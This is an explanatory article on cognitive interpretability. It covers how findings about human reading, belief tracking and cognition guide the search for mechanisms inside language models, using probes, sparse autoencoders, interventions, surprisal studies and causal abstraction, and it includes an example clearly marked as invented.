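# Using cognitive science to decide where to look for mechanisms inside language models

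## What does it mean to search a language model with ideas from cognitive science?

Readers tend to linger on the last word of a sentence or clause. *Analyzing Wrap-Up Effects through an Information-Theoretic Lens* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) describes this habit as well known but still poorly explained. A researcher studying language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can take the habit as a hint and check whether a model gathers information about a sentence at the full stop.

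Cognitive science studies how human and animal minds process information. Researchers search a language model with its ideas when they use a finding or theory about minds to decide where to look and what to look for, then test whether the model contains something that does the same job. A cognitive hypothesis is a claim about a model's internals that comes from such a finding or theory. It proposes a mechanism, meaning the parts of a model, and the interactions between them, that cause a given behaviour.

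Researchers need a way to choose which parts of a language model to study, because a model with billions of parameters has millions of neurons, too many to examine closely one by one. The field has no accepted method for picking out the neurons that matter to a given question. Davies and Khakzar (2024) call this the needle-in-a-haystack problem in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*.

### How a language model computes

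A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model first looks up a list of numbers for each token in the text. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer changes them. The list that a layer computes for one token is called an activation.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions in the text. An attention head computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for that token and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head copies from that key's position to the current one. The feed-forward network works on each position separately, transforming the information already there and often supplying stored facts.

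Neither part overwrites the activation. Each adds its output to what is already there:

new activation = old activation + attention output + feed-forward output

This running total is the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. At any depth it equals the token's starting list plus everything earlier layers have added at that position, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Researchers can therefore split a prediction into contributions from separate components. This also makes the question about full stops more precise. A full stop means very little by itself, so if its activation holds the gist of a sentence, attention heads must have carried it there.

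A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation produces about 131 million numbers to search when it processes a text of 1,000 tokens. If the text has 50 sentences, a hypothesis about sentence ends cuts the positions to examine from 1,000 to 50.

### Why one neuron rarely equals one concept

A neuron is a single unit in a feed-forward network. Some neurons respond almost only to one concept, such as "blue", but many respond strongly to several concepts that people would consider unrelated. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and they make a model harder to interpret than it would be if each neuron stood for one concept.

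The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more properties than it has dimensions. If a model has only two neurons to represent three properties, at least one neuron must help represent more than one property. A space with thousands of dimensions has a great many directions that are almost at right angles, which a model can use with little interference between them. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, citing work in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough for each property to have its own.

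For this reason, researchers mostly look for features rather than neurons. A feature is a pattern in activations, often a direction, that represents a property of the text or task. If the feature is a direction, its dot product with an activation measures how strongly the property is present, and adding more of the direction should shift the model's behaviour accordingly. Some features have more complicated shapes than a straight line. A direction may also capture only part of how a model represents a property. For example, researchers have found a direction that turns a model's refusals up or down, but the model may also represent refusal in other places and forms.

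### Four tools

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from activations. Davies and Khakzar use parts of speech as their example. The researcher runs "The cat meows for dinner" through the model, records the activation at each word, and trains the probe to label the words determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. If the probe also succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about parts of speech, but the model may not use it. A flexible enough probe can also learn the task by itself, whatever the model contains, so many researchers keep to linear probes, which can only weight the activation values and add them up.

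Somebody has to name the property before a probe can look for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such instruction. It is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. According to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the activation has numbers. In the standard version, training minimises

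‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the activation, ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and z is the list of feature strengths. The first term punishes poor reconstruction. The second punishes the total strength of the features, which drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for, either from the texts that activate it most or from the words it makes more likely. If a feature promotes "Food" and "food", they label it "food". An SAE can thus turn up patterns that nobody thought to ask about, but the labels are interpretations, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the extracted features may be illusory or have no effect on what the model does.

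To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers intervene on its activations. They remove, add or swap part of an activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The best-known example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studies Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model reaches Austin through an internal representation of Texas. When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered Sacramento. *MicroLens* (2026) reports the same result for Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. A readout tool can find Texas at the word "Dallas" from layer 6. Texas appears at the end of the question at layer 23, and Austin appears there only at layer 26. That order suggests two steps of inference, but the swap is needed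 to show that the second step depends on the first.

An intervention can also repair a damaged computation. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Meng and colleagues (2022) tested how a model recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They added noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which made the probability of "Seattle" collapse. Then they restored the original activations one location at a time and measured how much of the probability returned. It recovered most at two locations, the early feed-forward layers at the words "Space Needle" and later attention at the final token. The model apparently retrieves the fact at the first location and moves it to the second.

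A circuit joins such findings into a map that accounts for one behaviour. Its nodes are components or features, and its links show how information flows between them. For the Dallas question, the circuit runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) covers 100 questions of this form, where the middle step is a US state in half and a country in the other half. An automated procedure found a group of features for the middle step in 97 of them. Setting that group to zero made the right answer less likely, and doubling its strength made it more likely. A circuit can show step by step how a behaviour comes about, but only for the inputs and measure of success that the researchers chose, and other choices may yield a different map.

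A probe can show that information is present in a model, but it takes an intervention to show that the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues therefore rate the causal evidence from probes as weak and that from interventions and circuits as strong. Interventions take more computation, since each one usually requires running the model again, and the change itself can produce artefacts. A common compromise is to use probes to shortlist layers and positions, then intervene only on those.

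### Surprisal

Surprisal links a model's predictions to human reading. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the word that actually comes next:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | preceding words)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A word to which the model gave a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, because 2³ = 8, and a word the model was certain of has a surprisal of zero. Surprisals can be added because the probabilities of successive words multiply. A word at 1/8 followed by a word at 1/4 have a total surprisal of 3 + 2 = 5 bits, which matches their joint probability of 1/32. When a model splits a word into several tokens, researchers can therefore add the surprisals of the tokens to get the surprisal of the word, as Meister and colleagues did.

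Many experiments have found that people take longer to read words with higher surprisal, but the relation is looser than the formula suggests. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) note in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that different models give substantially different values for the same text, and that larger models do not necessarily predict reading times better. Surprisal also describes a model's output, so two models could agree on every value but compute it by different mechanisms.

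### The approach and its neighbours

Most of this work goes by other names, chiefly "cognitive interpretability". *CogInterp*, the organisers' abstract for the workshop of that name at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, defines the term as lying between behavioural evaluation, which measures what a model does, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside. For the Dallas question, a behavioural test records whether the model answers Austin. A mechanistic analysis might list the attention heads and features involved. A cognitive description is that the model first recalls the state and then the state's capital, which could equally describe a person.

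This approach uses the same tools as other interpretability research but takes its hypotheses from cognitive science. Davies and Khakzar distinguish methods in which researchers choose the concepts in advance, as with probes, from methods that discover concepts in the activations, as with SAEs. Researchers who start from a cognitive hypothesis choose their concepts in advance, based on evidence about minds. In automated discovery, an algorithm or AI agent finds features or circuits without a prior theory of what they are. The two approaches are easy to combine. For example, someone with a hypothesis about sentence ends may well search an SAE's dictionary for features that are active at full stops.

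A neighbouring field uses language models as models of the human mind, to draw conclusions about people. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026), a typical example, uses ordinary sentences to fit a statistical model that predicts reading time from surprisal and each word's length, frequency and position. It then applies the statistical model to garden-path sentences, whose openings lead readers into a wrong analysis ("The horse raced past the barn fell"), to see how much of the slowdown in reading surprisal can predict. Shah and colleagues, who review research of this kind, argue that a match in behaviour is never enough to make a language model an explanation of human thought, because the model may solve the same task with different representations and a different algorithm. The same warning applies when the aim is to understand the language model. If it behaves like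 a person, that is a reason to look inside it for a similar mechanism, but not yet evidence that one is there.

Searching a model with ideas from cognitive science is also likely to be confused with designing explanations to suit the people who use them. For example, a bank that has to tell an applicant why a model turned down a loan needs an explanation the applicant can follow. Barez and colleagues mean something similar when they call mechanistic interpretability "largely human-centric", meaning that it aims for an understanding humans can reason about. In the cognitive science approach, people are the source of the initial hypothesis, and the resulting explanation may be as technical as any other. "Human-centric interpretability" is a poor label for this approach because "human-centric" can describe both and the phrase has no settled meaning.

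The work became an organised field with the first workshop on Interpreting Cognition in Deep Learning Models, CogInterp (2025), held in San Diego on 7 December 2025. In CogInterp's *Call for Papers*, the organisers asked for behavioural accounts of the generalisations and shortcuts that models have learned, processing accounts of the algorithms behind complex behaviour, and developmental accounts of how abilities emerge in training. They listed two kinds of work as potentially out of scope: behavioural experiments on models that aim to explain the human mind, and studies of narrow skills, such as finding the neurons that respond to prominent monuments. The papers listed in CogInterp's *Accepted Papers* covered topics ranging from belief tracking and cognitive maps to sarcasm, and included "Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!"

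## Why should findings about people say anything about a language model?

A brain and a language model have almost nothing physical in common, so a finding about readers may seem an odd guide to a model's internals. The argument for using it has four steps:

1. People and language models face the same problem: they have to predict and use language.
2. Models learn from text that human minds produced.
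3. Different systems that face the same problem may arrive at the same good solution.
4. Researchers who do not know how a model solves a problem should therefore try the human solution first.

### How far each step holds

People predict as they read, which shows in their reading times and in their brains' weaker responses to predictable words. But they predict in order to understand, while a model's main training rewards it only for giving a high probability to the next token. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by McCoy and colleagues that show how much this difference can matter. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 but 17% when it was 29, presumably because "30" is more common in text. It decoded a simple cipher 51% of the time when the hidden message was a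 likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. A person who can count 30 letters can also count 29, so here the training objective was a better guide to the model's behaviour than human behaviour was.

The training text shapes how models learn. *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*, Lampinen's essay on his own and his colleagues' research, gives the example of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Stephanie Chan and her collaborators suspected that this ability arises from two properties of natural language. A few words are very common while a great many are rare, and a word that has appeared once in a document is likely to appear there again. The researchers trained models from scratch on artificial data in which they could vary both properties, and the two together were enough to produce the ability. There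 are too many rare items to memorise, and because items repeat, a model does better when it uses what it has just seen.

Still, text records what people wrote and leaves out most of how they came to write it. A model could learn the product without the process. (The reflection hypothesis, a stronger idea, holds that regularities in the training data reappear as regularities in activations.)

There is some evidence that different systems converge on the same solution. N-gram statistics record how often each short sequence of n words occurs. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, note that several different kinds of neural network learn these statistics when trained to predict the next word, which may mean that any good predictor should. But convergence also depends on the resources each system has. For example, a reader who forgets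 the start of a long sentence needs some way to compress it, while a model that can look back at every word may not.

A human solution can be worth looking for in a model even if it is unlikely to be there. It only has to be more likely than the alternatives a researcher could test with the same effort. Assuming that a model must do things the way people do would be anthropocentric bias.

### Marr's three levels

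The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that researchers can study any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level is about the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level is about how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The implementation level is about the physical parts that carry out those steps.

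One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level, every working register adds, so the total cannot depend on the order in which the shopper presents the items. At the algorithmic level, one register might add in decimal and another in binary. At the implementation level, one might use gears and another transistors, and someone who knows only that both add cannot tell which is which.

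The argument from shared problems weakens from the computational level to the algorithmic and implementation levels. It is strongest at the computational level because whatever follows from the problem itself applies to any system that solves it well. At the algorithmic level, where most cognitive hypotheses belong, it gives only a reason to look for the same algorithm in a model. Ku and colleagues give the example of birds, which all obey the same aerodynamics but flap and soar in different ways. At the implementation level, the argument gives almost no guidance. Knowing that a certain brain region handles grammar, for example, does not suggest which layer of a model to examine.

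Ku and colleagues match each level with a set of methods. At the computational level, researchers compare a model with an ideal solution. For example, the probabilities that an event will and will not happen should add up to 1. GPT-4's judgements broke such rules, and its errors resembled those that people make. At the algorithmic level, researchers can study a model's error patterns and similarity judgements, as psychologists did with people before they could record brain activity. At the implementation level, they borrow methods from neuroscience and intervene on the model's parts. Ku and colleagues see the computational level as a good starting point because people wrote the training objective and so already understand that part of the system.

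Davies and Khakzar concentrate on the algorithmic level. They point out that, without some interpretation, a description at this level can say only that a model's representations are lists of numbers and its algorithm is the full sequence of calculations, which is true of every model and explains nothing. They divide interpretation into finding out what properties the activations represent and finding out what operations the model performs on them. They compare the move towards studying models' internals to a change in psychology in the 1960s, when psychologists stopped explaining behaviour purely by stimulus and response and began to study mental representations.

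Lampinen writes that the contributions from cognitive science he has found most useful are mainly methods, such as reducing a phenomenon to its essentials, designing controlled experiments, and asking what behaviour the training data would reward. Very few involved a specific discovery about how natural minds work. This is one researcher's experience, but it supports borrowing psychologists' methods more than their findings. He also warns against inferring a model's computation from its representations. In his group's experiments, models represented simple or common features more strongly than complex or rare ones, even when both played an equal part in the computation. An SAE is rewarded in training for reconstructing the strongest signals, so it can give a distorted picture of which features matter to the computation.

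### Better predictors, worse fit to readers

Researchers can use reading times to test the argument where it should be strongest. If people and models are solving the same prediction problem, then the better a model predicts, the better its surprisals should fit human reading times.

For some years, language models that predicted the next word more accurately also predicted human reading times better. But from about 2022 researchers began to report the opposite, as Oh and Linzen (2026) recount in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*. They show that the fit to reading times improves with a model's accuracy up to a point and then declines. This pattern appears both in the Natural Stories corpus, where people press a key to reveal each word (self-paced reading), and in the Dundee corpus, where an eye tracker follows people reading newspaper editorials. In Pythia,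 a family of models with public snapshots from throughout training, Oh and Schuler (2023) found that the fit peaked after about 2 billion of the 300 billion tokens of training text.

Oh and Linzen's explanation is that the models now predict better than people can, because they have better long-term and short-term memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3's training data contained as many as 15 trillion. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model trained on that much text gives a high probability to "Tupelo", which many readers do not expect. In the short term, a transformer, the type of network behind most current models, keeps a representation of every earlier word in its context, with no decay. People struggle to work out what ate the malt in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", and the models'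 surprisals fail to predict how much readers slow down there. In several studies, limiting a model's access to earlier words brought its surprisals closer to human reading times. Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary, since most of it comes from ordinary texts not designed to test memory.

Michaelov and Levy offer a different explanation, that reading times mostly follow the statistics of single words and word pairs. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and they have to plan each eye movement in advance. Michaelov and Levy estimate that readers are committed to leaving a word at most 450 milliseconds after their eyes landed on the previous one, when the brain may still be activating the previous word's meaning. Any prediction that affects eye movements this early probably rests on a shallow reading of the context.

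The data fit this account fairly well. In the Provo eye-tracking corpus, word frequency and word-pair statistics correlated best with reading times, and statistics for longer sequences correlated less well. The Pythia models' surprisal generally fitted reading times best at about the point in training when it most resembled n-gram statistics.

Both explanations may be partly right. If Oh and Linzen are right, people and models face the same problem with such different memories that the best solution for one is not the best for the other. If Michaelov and Levy are right, reading times capture only the quick, shallow part of human prediction, and the mismatch shows little about the rest. In either case, being better at the shared problem did not make a model more like people.

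### Surprisal from the inner layers

All of these surprisals came from the end of the network. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) studied predictions from earlier layers. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step directly to the activation at an inner layer, skipping the layers in between. As a check, they used the tuned lens, which first adjusts the activation with a small transformation trained for that layer. They tested 21 models, with between 14 million and 66 billion parameters, on 15 sets of human data.

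Their measure was the gain in log-likelihood, or how much more probable the human data become when a statistical model knows the word's surprisal:

ΔLL = log-likelihood with the word's surprisal − log-likelihood without it

Both versions already include the word's length and frequency, and the length, frequency and surprisal of the two words before it. The table gives some of Kuribayashi and colleagues' results, averaged over models and multiplied by 1,000. Gaze duration is the time from when the eyes first land on a word until they leave it. In the Maze task, people choose which of two words can continue a sentence.

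| Data | First fifth of layers | Last fifth of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 23.59 | 7.11 |
| UCL corpus, self-paced reading | 24.51 | 1.81 |
| Dundee, gaze duration | 16.49 | 10.44 |
| ZuCo, gaze duration | 34.84 | 9.75 |
| Sentences from Vasishth and colleagues, gaze duration | 8.93 | 12.01 |
| Natural Stories, Maze task | 1.63 | 31.81 |

Early layers mostly fit the fast measures better, and late layers fit the slow Maze task. When Kuribayashi and colleagues used each model's best layer, larger models generally fit at least as well as smaller ones, which reversed the earlier trend, except on the Maze data from Natural Stories. In a further test on 13 languages, the last layer was not the best in 55 of 66 cases, but larger models still did worse in several languages.

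Choosing the best layer after seeing the results can show that some layer of a large model gives predictions that fit readers well, but it is weak evidence about how model size affects fit. The last layer is one of the candidates, so the best layer can never do worse than the last. The models had between 6 and 64 layers, and a model with more layers has more chances of a good fit. Kuribayashi and colleagues checked that their result did not depend on a few lucky layers. Typically about 80% of a large model's layers beat the best last-layer result in its family, although on the Dundee data the share ranged from about 80% for several models to zero for one Pythia model. However, they chose the layer and measured its fit on the same data, as Riccio and Maturo (2026) point out in *The Depth of a Prediction*.

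Another possible explanation is that early layers fit reading times simply because their predictions are unfinished. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that the earlier a layer is, the more closely its surprisal follows simple word-pair statistics. If Michaelov and Levy are right that reading times follow those statistics too, early layers would fit reading times even if nothing else in them worked as a reader does.

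Riccio and Maturo ran a stricter test. They looked at how each word's surprisal changes from layer to layer and calculated its "resolution depth", the average depth at which the change happens:

D = Σ vᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|

Here sᵢ is the surprisal after layer i, and vᵢ is the depth of the step into that layer, as a fraction of the network. Suppose two words in a four-layer model both start at a surprisal of 10 and end at 3, so their final surprisal doesn't distinguish them. If the first word's surprisal goes 10, 4, 3, 3, 3, its D is 0.16. If the second's goes 10, 10, 9, 9, 3, its D is 0.80.

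Researchers tested ten language models on 81,957 words from eight English corpora and measured the fit on text that the statistical model had not seen. The comparison already included the best single layer, which they chose using only the training portion. Readers spent longer on words that the language model resolved late, and on the words that followed, than on equally surprising words that it resolved early. The effect disappeared when they shuffled the order of the layers, and untrained networks did not show it.

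But resolution depth added only 0.26 thousandths of a nat (the natural-log unit of likelihood) per word, compared with 12.05 for final-layer surprisal. The gain also varied so much that its average across corpora was indistinguishable from zero. So the order of a model's layers seems to carry some information about human reading, but far too little to direct a search by itself.

Human reading data also don't always point to the same depth in a model. Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Probing for Reading Times*, predicted reading times from whole activations. In English, early layers beat surprisal for the time spent on a first visit to a word, but surprisal was often as good or better for total reading time. In Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, single numbers such as surprisal frequently did at least as well as the activations. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal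 Profiles* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports that shallow layers fit ordinary reading better, while deep layers fit grammatically difficult constructions better.

### Why predicting a brain is not sharing its computation

Researchers have also compared models with brains directly. They give a model text that people read or heard while their brain activity was recorded, then fit a regression that predicts the recordings from the model's activations. In the most cited study of this kind, Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) tested 43 models. In one dataset, the best model, GPT2-XL, accounted for all the variance that any model could be expected to explain. They took the results as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language.

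However, a model's activations and a listener's brain both respond to the same text, so anything in the text that affects both will make them correlate. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. The original study had split the data at random, so sentences from one passage could fall in both the training and the test set. Brain activity changes slowly, so responses to neighbouring sentences are easy to predict from each other. Hadidi and colleagues built a dummy model that contained no information about language and only treated nearby moments as similar. With random splits, it predicted the recordings about as well as GPT2-XL or better.

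When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages, the dummy's score fell to zero and GPT2-XL's stayed above it, so some of the link survived. But in two of the three datasets, the pattern of which layers fitted best largely reversed. A researcher who had used the original pattern to choose a layer would have looked in the wrong place. They add that many other studies avoid these errors.

Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, separates several claims that a good prediction might seem to support. The weakest is that a model's activations help predict brain activity at all. A stronger claim is that they do so better than matched controls, such as random features of the same size or the model's own features shifted in time. A still stronger claim is that the pattern the model predicts across recording sites is similar to the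 one found in other brain data. The strongest is that the model and the brain carry out the same computation.

Jia tested eight small models on three sets of recordings from people listening to speech or watching films. Raw predictions were often positive, but only 67 of 432 combinations of dataset, model, layer and language-related quantity passed the test against controls. None of the 67 involved surprisal, the quantity we would most expect to pass if the argument from a shared problem were right. Averaged over participants, the models did worse than the best control in all three datasets. Similarity across recording sites was 0.10 to 0.12 for the models and 0.31 to 0.40 for the best controls.

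Comparing a model with whichever control scores best favors the control, for the same reason that picking the model's best layer favors the model. But when Jia compared the models with five types of control separately, the models did no better than four of them. The method could detect a strong artificial signal planted in the data, but it might have missed a weak real one.

Jia looked for a shared computation by removing one quantity at a time, such as surprisal or the position of phrase boundaries, from the model's features. If brain and model both computed that quantity, removing it should damage the matching prediction more than the others. Predictions got worse in 2,704 of 3,348 cases, but the damage was not selective enough to single out any quantity. Even a selective result would not have shown that the language model itself uses any of these quantities to produce its next word, because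 Jia changed only the features that went into the regression.

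## How is a finding about people turned into a test inside a model?

Psychologists describe what people do, so researchers have to restate a finding about people in terms of layers and activations before they can look for it in a model. The steps below use an example in which a model reads a short story about a key. Every story and number in the example is invented, though researchers have run real experiments on belief tracking.

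1. State the human finding. People can predict that someone will look for a key where she last saw it, even if they know that it has since moved.
2. Restate it as a function, without mentioning brains or experience. The system keeps a record of where each character last saw an object, separate from where the object is, and uses that record to answer questions about the character.
3. Name the internal variable that would perform the function. Here it is the place where a character, Mara, believes the key to be.
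4. Write matched inputs that differ in that variable and in as little else as possible.
5. Find where in the model the variable might be, for example with a probe.
6. Change the variable and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.
7. Compare the result with controls and rival explanations.
8. Repeat the test on other models.

The second step is needed because "people put themselves in Mara's place" describes an experience, which researchers can't search for in a model's activations. Restating it as "the answer depends on a stored location that changes only when Mara sees the key move" gives a claim about how the answer is produced, which an experiment can show to be false of a model.

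For the fourth step, suppose that in story A Mara puts the key in the drawer and leaves the room. Tom moves the key to the box, and Mara comes back. In story B, Mara stays and watches Tom move it. A model that tracks her belief should predict that she will look in the drawer in A and in the box in B. The key ends up in the box in both stories, and both mention the drawer first, so neither the key's real location nor the order of the hiding places can explain the different answers.

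In *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, Budding and Zednik (2024) argue that a good explanation of this kind must both reproduce the system's behaviour and identify causes inside the system that researchers can change.

### Swapping a variable between two runs

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the algorithm and the network as sets of variables that determine one another. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if each of its variables corresponds to some part of the network, and changing the variable has the same effect as changing that part. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) suggests linguistics and cognitive science as sources of candidate algorithms.

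Researchers test the match with an interchange intervention. They run the model on input A, insert the candidate variable's activation from input B, and check whether the output becomes what the algorithm predicts. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* introduces the idea with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. Let input A be 1, 2, 3 and input B be 4, 5, 6. If researchers take the activation that supposedly holds B's first sum, 4 + 5 = 9, and insert it into the run on A, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. Without the intervention, it would output 6 for A and 15 for B, so an output of 12 is evidence for that intermediate step.

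Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[network's output after swap i = algorithm's output after swap i]

N is the number of swaps, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. If A and B are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a test that began with a puzzle from animal psychology. The participant sees two pairs of objects. The objects within a pair are either the same or different, and the participant has to decide whether this relation is the same in both pairs. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not shown that they can. A natural algorithm is to compare the objects within each pair, and then compare the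 two results.

Let A be triangle, triangle, triangle, square, and let B be square, triangle, triangle, triangle. The right answer to both is "no", since each has one matching pair and one mismatched pair. But if the result for B's first pair ("different") replaces the result for A's first pair, both of A's results are "different" and its answer should become "yes". Researchers trained a small network on the task and found that it implemented this algorithm. They could match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network only after rotating the activations, which means describing them along new directions instead of neuron by neuron.

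Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically. It leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts a direction until swapping the activation's value along it produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the swap, which for a single direction amounts to

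new activation = b + ((s − b) · a) a

where b is the activation from input A, s is the activation from input B, and a is the direction, with length 1. If b measures −2 along the direction and s measures 3, the swap adds 5 units of a and leaves the rest of the activation as it was.

DAS looks for a direction that makes the swap succeed, so success on the training examples is weak evidence for the proposed variable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a variant of DAS to look for the carried digit in addition in two versions of a model. DAS was trained on 1,024 pairs of problems, but on 64 new pairs the swap produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. Such a failure is evidence against the model representing the carried digit in that place and form, though it may still represent it in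 some other way.

### Results for the invented example

Suppose researchers have found a candidate direction for Mara's belief. They write 200 new story pairs like A and B, with different characters, objects and hiding places, and keep only the pairs that the model answers correctly without any intervention. They then change the activation in story A and count how often the answer switches to the one for story B.

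| Change to the activation in story A | Answers that switch as predicted (invented) |
|---|---|
| Candidate direction, with its value from story B | 164 of 200 (82%) |
| Random direction, change of equal size | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Direction for an unrelated feature, morning or evening, change of equal size | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Whole activation from story B | 178 of 200 (89%) |

With 200 pairs, the margin of error on 82% is about 5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap between the candidate and the first two controls. The random direction rules out the possibility that any disturbance of this size would change the answer. This is a fairly weak control, because most random directions may have little effect on later layers. The unrelated feature is a stricter control, which rules out the possibility that changing anything the model represents about the story would switch the answer.

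Swapping the whole activation shows how much this place in the model can contribute. Part of the activation should not carry more information about Mara's belief than the whole, so if the candidate direction had scored 97%, researchers should suspect that training had produced a direction that forces the answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) examined 16,489 places inside networks where a direction learned by DAS had an unusually large effect. At 8,800 of them, swapping that direction gave the predicted answer significantly more often than swapping the whole activation did.

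The controls have to be realistic too. An artificial change may push a network into a state that ordinary inputs never produce, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) takes up. In *Beyond the Readout* (2026), a study of how a model represents numbers, researchers therefore took their random changes from the activations for unrelated numbers. The matched swap produced the intended number 80% of the time, and the random change did so 9% of the time. But in 49% of cases, the answer after the random change ended in the last digit of the unrelated number. If the researchers had counted every changed answer as a success, the control would have looked much more like the matched swap.

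None of these controls rules out a rival explanation that fits stories A and B equally well. For example, the direction might record whether Mara saw the key move, rather than where she thinks it is. A third story can help test this. In story C, the key starts in the box and Tom moves it to the drawer after Mara leaves, so she still believes it is in the box. If the direction records her belief, swapping its value from C into A should change the answer from "drawer" to "box". If it records whether she saw the move, the answer should stay "drawer", because she misses the move in both stories. An unchanged answer could also mean that the direction marks a hiding place only as the first or second in the story.

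The direction might also just make the word "box" more likely. To check, researchers can do the swap in reverse, from A into B, and ask the model where the key really is. Mara now believes it is in the drawer, but the right answer is still "box". If the model outputs "drawer", the direction affects more than her belief.

Stories that the model gets wrong offer another check. Geiger, Harding and Icard require that a representation can be wrong. If the model incorrectly predicts where Mara will look because it has misrepresented her belief, the direction should encode that incorrect location.

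### Can a flexible enough map fit anything?

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) treats a high IIA as a sign that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this inference can be badly wrong. The problem lies in the alignment map, the function that converts activations into a form that represents each of the algorithm's variables separately. A rotation is a simple alignment map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows much more complicated ones.

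If the map can be any reversible function, they prove, then any algorithm for a task can fit any network that performs the task. The proof makes some further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

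Roughly, a complicated enough map can recover the exact input from an activation, compute the algorithm's answer, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. Researchers then credit the network with a computation that the map performs.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They gave Pythia models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. IIA reached 100% with a flexible map, even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With a linear map, IIA roughly followed the model's ability to do the task during training.

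The flexible map did badly when the test sentences used names not in its training examples, so testing on new material catches some false matches. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the model stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, and they have no principled way to do so.

In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper for the first CogInterp workshop, Salhan and Voudouris reply that linguistic theory can restrict the maps. They would allow only maps that fit a known linguistic rule, then predict what should happen when researchers switch the rule off or force it on. In their Turkish example, "n" becomes "ŋ" (the sound at the end of "sing") before "g". So "sen" plus "ge" becomes "seŋge", while "sen"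 plus "de" stays "sende". If a model has an internal feature for this rule, removing the feature should change "seŋge" to "senge", and forcing it on should change "sende" to "seŋde".

The main strength of the proposal is that these predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong, but Salhan and Voudouris offer them as predictions, not results. A linguistic rule also describes what a variable does, not how a network stores it, so we can't use it to determine whether the right map is linear. Few theories of belief or memory are as exact as a rule about Turkish consonants.

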